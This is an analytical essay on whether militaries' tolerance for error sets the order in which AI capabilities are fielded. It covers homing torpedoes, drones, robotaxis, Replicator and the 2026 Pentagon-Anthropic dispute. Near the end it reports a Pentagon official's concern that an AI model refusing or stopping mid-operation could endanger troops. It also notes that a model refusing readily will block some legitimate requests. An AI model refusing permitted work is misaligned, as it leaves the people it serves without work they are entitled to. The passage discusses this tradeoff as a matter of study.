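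| Capability | First use | Conditions it meets | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes that home on sound | 1943 | Attritable, few civilians nearby | Yes |
| Automatic guns that defend ships | 1980 | Few civilians in range, crew watching | Yes |
| Drones that search for enemy radars | Early 1990s | Attritable | Yes |
| Image recognition for drone video | 2017 | Analysts check the output | Partly: consumer photo apps came first |
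| Terminal guidance on cheap drones | 2023 | Attritable, pilot picks the target | No: camera drones could follow a person by 2016 |
| Office language models | 2022 for the public, 2024 for US forces | Staff check the output | No |
| Driverless road vehicles | 2020 for the public, no comparable military fleet | Attritable if they carry only cargo | No |
| Autonomous attack on people | Disputed reports from 2020 | None, unless the area is empty of civilians | Yes |

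The American Mark 24 torpedo shows how much failure a navy would tolerate. Work on it began in December 1941, and by May 1943 aircraft were sinking German submarines with it. Aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived, and it circled until it detected propeller noise, then steered towards it. Only about a fifth of American attacks with it sank a submarine, but the rate for depth charges was about a tenth. Germany's homing torpedo could turn back towards the submarine that had fired it, so crews had to dive and keep quiet after a shot. Historians suspect that it sank one or two German submarines anyway. Germany kept using the torpedo because it was losing the battle in the Atlantic and badly needed a weapon against escort ships.

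In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips, to confuse a missile. Phalanx, the US Navy's automated ship-defence gun, fired at the chaff from the frigate USS Jarrett and hit the Missouri. Nobody was seriously hurt, and the Navy kept Phalanx in service.

Britain's Brimstone missile comes closer to isolating the effect of tolerance for error, because the Royal Air Force has used it in two ways. The original version, from 2005, was designed with columns of tanks in mind. It could search a chosen area by radar for armoured vehicles and attack one without further orders. In Afghanistan, British rules required a person to control each attack, so from 2008 the air force used a version that could also follow a laser beam pointed at the exact target. The radar could still search for vehicles, but British commanders would not rely on it where so many vehicles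 were civilian.

The table is weaker evidence than Brimstone, because errors tend to be rare in the same places where their consequences are minor. Propellers are loud, radars transmit signals that a receiver can match to a list, and the open sea contains little that resembles either. Telling a fighter from a farmer is much harder, and tolerance for error does not make the software better at it. Technical difficulty alone would therefore produce a similar order of fielding.

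Even the last row is uncertain. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which it described as lethal autonomous weapons, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones chose their own targets or that they killed anyone. Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut, in which quadcopters killed two soldiers, came about four years later.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Good Morning America that the United States had better military AI than Russia, but that Russia's lower concern for civilians and friendly troops made it willing to field AI faster. If he is right, tolerance for error affects how soon armed forces field AI. But Russia has also been fighting a large war under heavy jamming since 2022, which gave it more urgent reasons to hurry.

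### Jamming, staff shortages and data

Tolerance for error can't explain why attack drones with terminal guidance spread in 2024 rather than 2017, because armies had put up with missed shots all along. The Maverick, an American missile from 1972, could already lock on to a patch of a television picture, and DJI's Phantom 4, a camera drone sold to hobbyists from 2016, could follow a person whom its owner had marked on a screen. Jamming explains the timing much better. When pilots began losing their drones in the last few hundred metres, software that could finish the attack became worth paying for. Crews also turned to optical fibre, which solves the same problem without AI.

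Allen attributes the early fielding of image recognition to a shortage of people. The Pentagon was collecting more drone and satellite images than it had "trained eyeballs" to look at. The shortage also makes some errors easier to accept. If nobody was going to watch a recording, the army loses nothing when software misses a truck in it, but it can lose a great deal if the software wrongly marks a truck as hostile.

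The supply of training data is harder to separate from tolerance for error. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of battlefield drone video, which engineers could use to train software. Ukraine has this video because its crews flew a very large number of drones, most of which failed. An army that had waited for reliable drones would have had much less video to train on.

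Tolerance for error seems to matter most once an army has a pressing use for a capability and a product that roughly works. The army can then field the product sooner than a cautious buyer would. Without those two things, being willing to accept failures helps very little.

### Language models reached civilians first

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Armed forces were slower to adopt such tools, even for drafting memos, which should have been an easy use for an organisation that tolerates errors because users can read a memo before sending it. In September 2023 the US Space Force told its staff to stop using web-based AI tools because of concerns about data security. The US Air Force offered an experimental chatbot in June 2024, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform, in December 2025, starting with a Google model.

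More than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil by May 2026, according to Good Morning America. That is over 40 percent of its roughly three million staff, but the count includes anyone who has tried the platform once. By then the Pentagon had also signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

The Pentagon was thus about three years behind the public in adopting a product it could buy off the shelf. Both faced the same errors, and the military was in one respect less tolerant of them, because a leaked secret would harm it more than it would harm most people. Commercial availability decided the order here, because companies built these models for civilian customers and the armed forces bought them after sorting out security and contracts.

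### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are harder to reconcile with the claim. A robotaxi uses learned software to drive among pedestrians, with no driver to check its decisions, so a mistake can easily kill a bystander. Yet Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and aimed to reach a million a week by the end of the year. Baidu, in China, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

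*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, though they published their methods and the company must report its crashes to the government. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since only one or two people would have died in ordinary traffic over the 127 million miles the cars had driven without a driver through September 2025.

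Waymo reached driverless service by limiting where errors could happen. It mapped each city in detail, drove for years with a person ready to take over, and then removed that person one area at a time. An army can't do this kind of mapping and testing in a country before invading it.

American regulators did not demand perfection either. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, but it kept carrying passengers while it corrected the fault. Cruise, its main rival, was treated much more harshly than either Waymo or the Patriot batteries, which stayed in action after killing two allied airmen. In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless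 permits three weeks later, partly because the state thought the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

The US military wanted driverless vehicles before Waymo existed. In 2000, Congress passed a law setting a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon missed it by a wide margin. The comparison is unfair, because rough ground, ambushes and missing maps make the military's task harder than driving a taxi in Phoenix. But if tolerance for error decided which AI is fielded first, driverless supply trucks should have been among the first driverless vehicles in use, since losing one kills no driver.

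### Where tolerance did not prevent delay

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous drones and boats within two years. The plan was meant to correct what Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks called the "too-slow shift of U.S. military innovation" (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). Allen told Bajak that the Pentagon was still struggling to adopt advances from the previous breakthrough in machine learning.

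The programme's weapons were meant to be lost in large numbers, so it was close to an ideal test of whether tolerance for error gets systems fielded sooner. By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems rather than thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that some had proved unreliable, while others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers required. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate many different drones.

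Trials at sea went badly in the same year. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The Navy paused a contract for the control software. The Wall Street Journal reported that in a separate exercise that May, more than a dozen boats running software from the weapons company Anduril stopped responding to commands and became hazards to other vessels. Sailors warned in a report that the fault could lead to deaths. Anduril replied that such failures were a normal part of development.

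A navy can plan to lose half its drone boats to the enemy and still need them to follow commands. These failures also endangered American sailors, a kind of harm the Pentagon has long been reluctant to accept.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. He said the buying system could not keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). He also argued that what mattered in Ukraine was a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants troops and engineers to improve equipment together, and decisions and money to move closer to front-line units. The announcement included new career paths for specialists in autonomy.

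Most of these remedies concern contracts, organisation and careers. Hegseth has separately called testing a "blocker" where it slows fielding, so he sees caution as part of the problem, but his plan suggests it is not the main part. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials aim to have the command working in a basic form by 1 October 2027, more than four years after Replicator's launch. A new command of this type needs legislation, although the memo's drafters wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

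### Anthropic and two meanings of "reliable"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about who may decide whether AI is reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where staff used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Its contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on the 26th.

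Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the best current AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would put troops and civilians at risk. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be essential. He said that he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

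Anthropic gave no error rate to support this. In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, it said it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and lacked confidence that the model would work reliably or safely. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google backed its technical judgement in a joint letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Both companies had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

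Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the risk depends on the use. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples: the United States having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile in space, and a laser shooting down drones above a base where soldiers are sleeping. Both involve defensive fire at machines, for which militaries have accepted automation since the 1980s. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but that he could not predict every use the Pentagon might need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

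Michael also argued that Congress and the Pentagon already had rules on surveillance and autonomy, and that it was "not democratic" for a company to add its own (*Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, Breaking Defense, 2026). Pentagon officials said the dispute was about whether a private company could dictate how the government used technology in war, and denied that it was about lethal weapons or surveillance (*Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*, OPB, 2026).

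But Michael also worried about reliability. He told Fortune (2026) that he had imagined a guardrail or a refusal stopping the software mid-operation and leaving American troops at risk. Anthropic feared unintended engagements, while Michael feared mission failure. Reducing one risk can increase the other, as with false positives and false negatives on a radar. A model that refuses more readily will refuse some legitimate requests, while one that never refuses will carry out some mistaken ones. The right balance for a missile battery may be wrong for a drone hunting trucks. Neither side published figures on how often either failure happens.

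On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal court in California set aside one version in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version, made under a broader law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

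The Washington judges ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, explains that the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't simply keep using old ones. It considered the company's good intentions irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor openly enforcing limits on the use of its product.

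The judges did not have to decide whether Claude could safely run a weapon. At the hearing in May, two of them had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to exclude it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons because of the same unpredictability.

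The Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but this took longer because Claude was built into so many systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other models. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report relaying the BBC, says the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

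Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, which matters most for the order of fielding. The Pentagon lost some months of work because one supplier had a stricter standard, but it still had access to the technology. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has since used a large language model to control a fully autonomous weapon.

### Does military use change civilian AI?

Military money helped create the robotaxi. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. No vehicle finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. DARPA held the race again the next year, and five vehicles completed the course. Google then hired engineers from the leading teams for the self-driving project it began in 2009, which became Waymo. DARPA's tolerance for failure mattered a great deal, but it applied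 to research in an empty desert, and Waymo, a civilian company, still had to make its cars safe enough for a city.

Pentagon funding for AI is now small compared with private investment. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in all. According to Breaking Defense, Michael put the leading American AI companies' planned investment at a trillion dollars over several years. If both figures are right, the contracts come to less than 0.1 percent of that investment, which is too little to determine how companies build general-purpose models.

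The government's power to punish may influence AI companies more than its contracts do. Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled business, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. President Trump also ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude. Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Such a company might loosen its limits on military use, and perhaps on domestic surveillance.

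Looser limits for military customers need not make civilian products less reliable, because a company can sell one version to the military and another to hospitals. Michael has asked for guardrails "tuned for military applications", and the Pentagon has begun using models adapted for it. No civilian regulator is publicly known to have accepted a higher error rate because an armed force did. Strict standards have sometimes passed from military to civilian engineering. For example, NASA has flown a version of the F-16's long-tested ground-collision avoidance software on a small drone, with a smartphone as the computer, in the hope of putting it in private aircraft.
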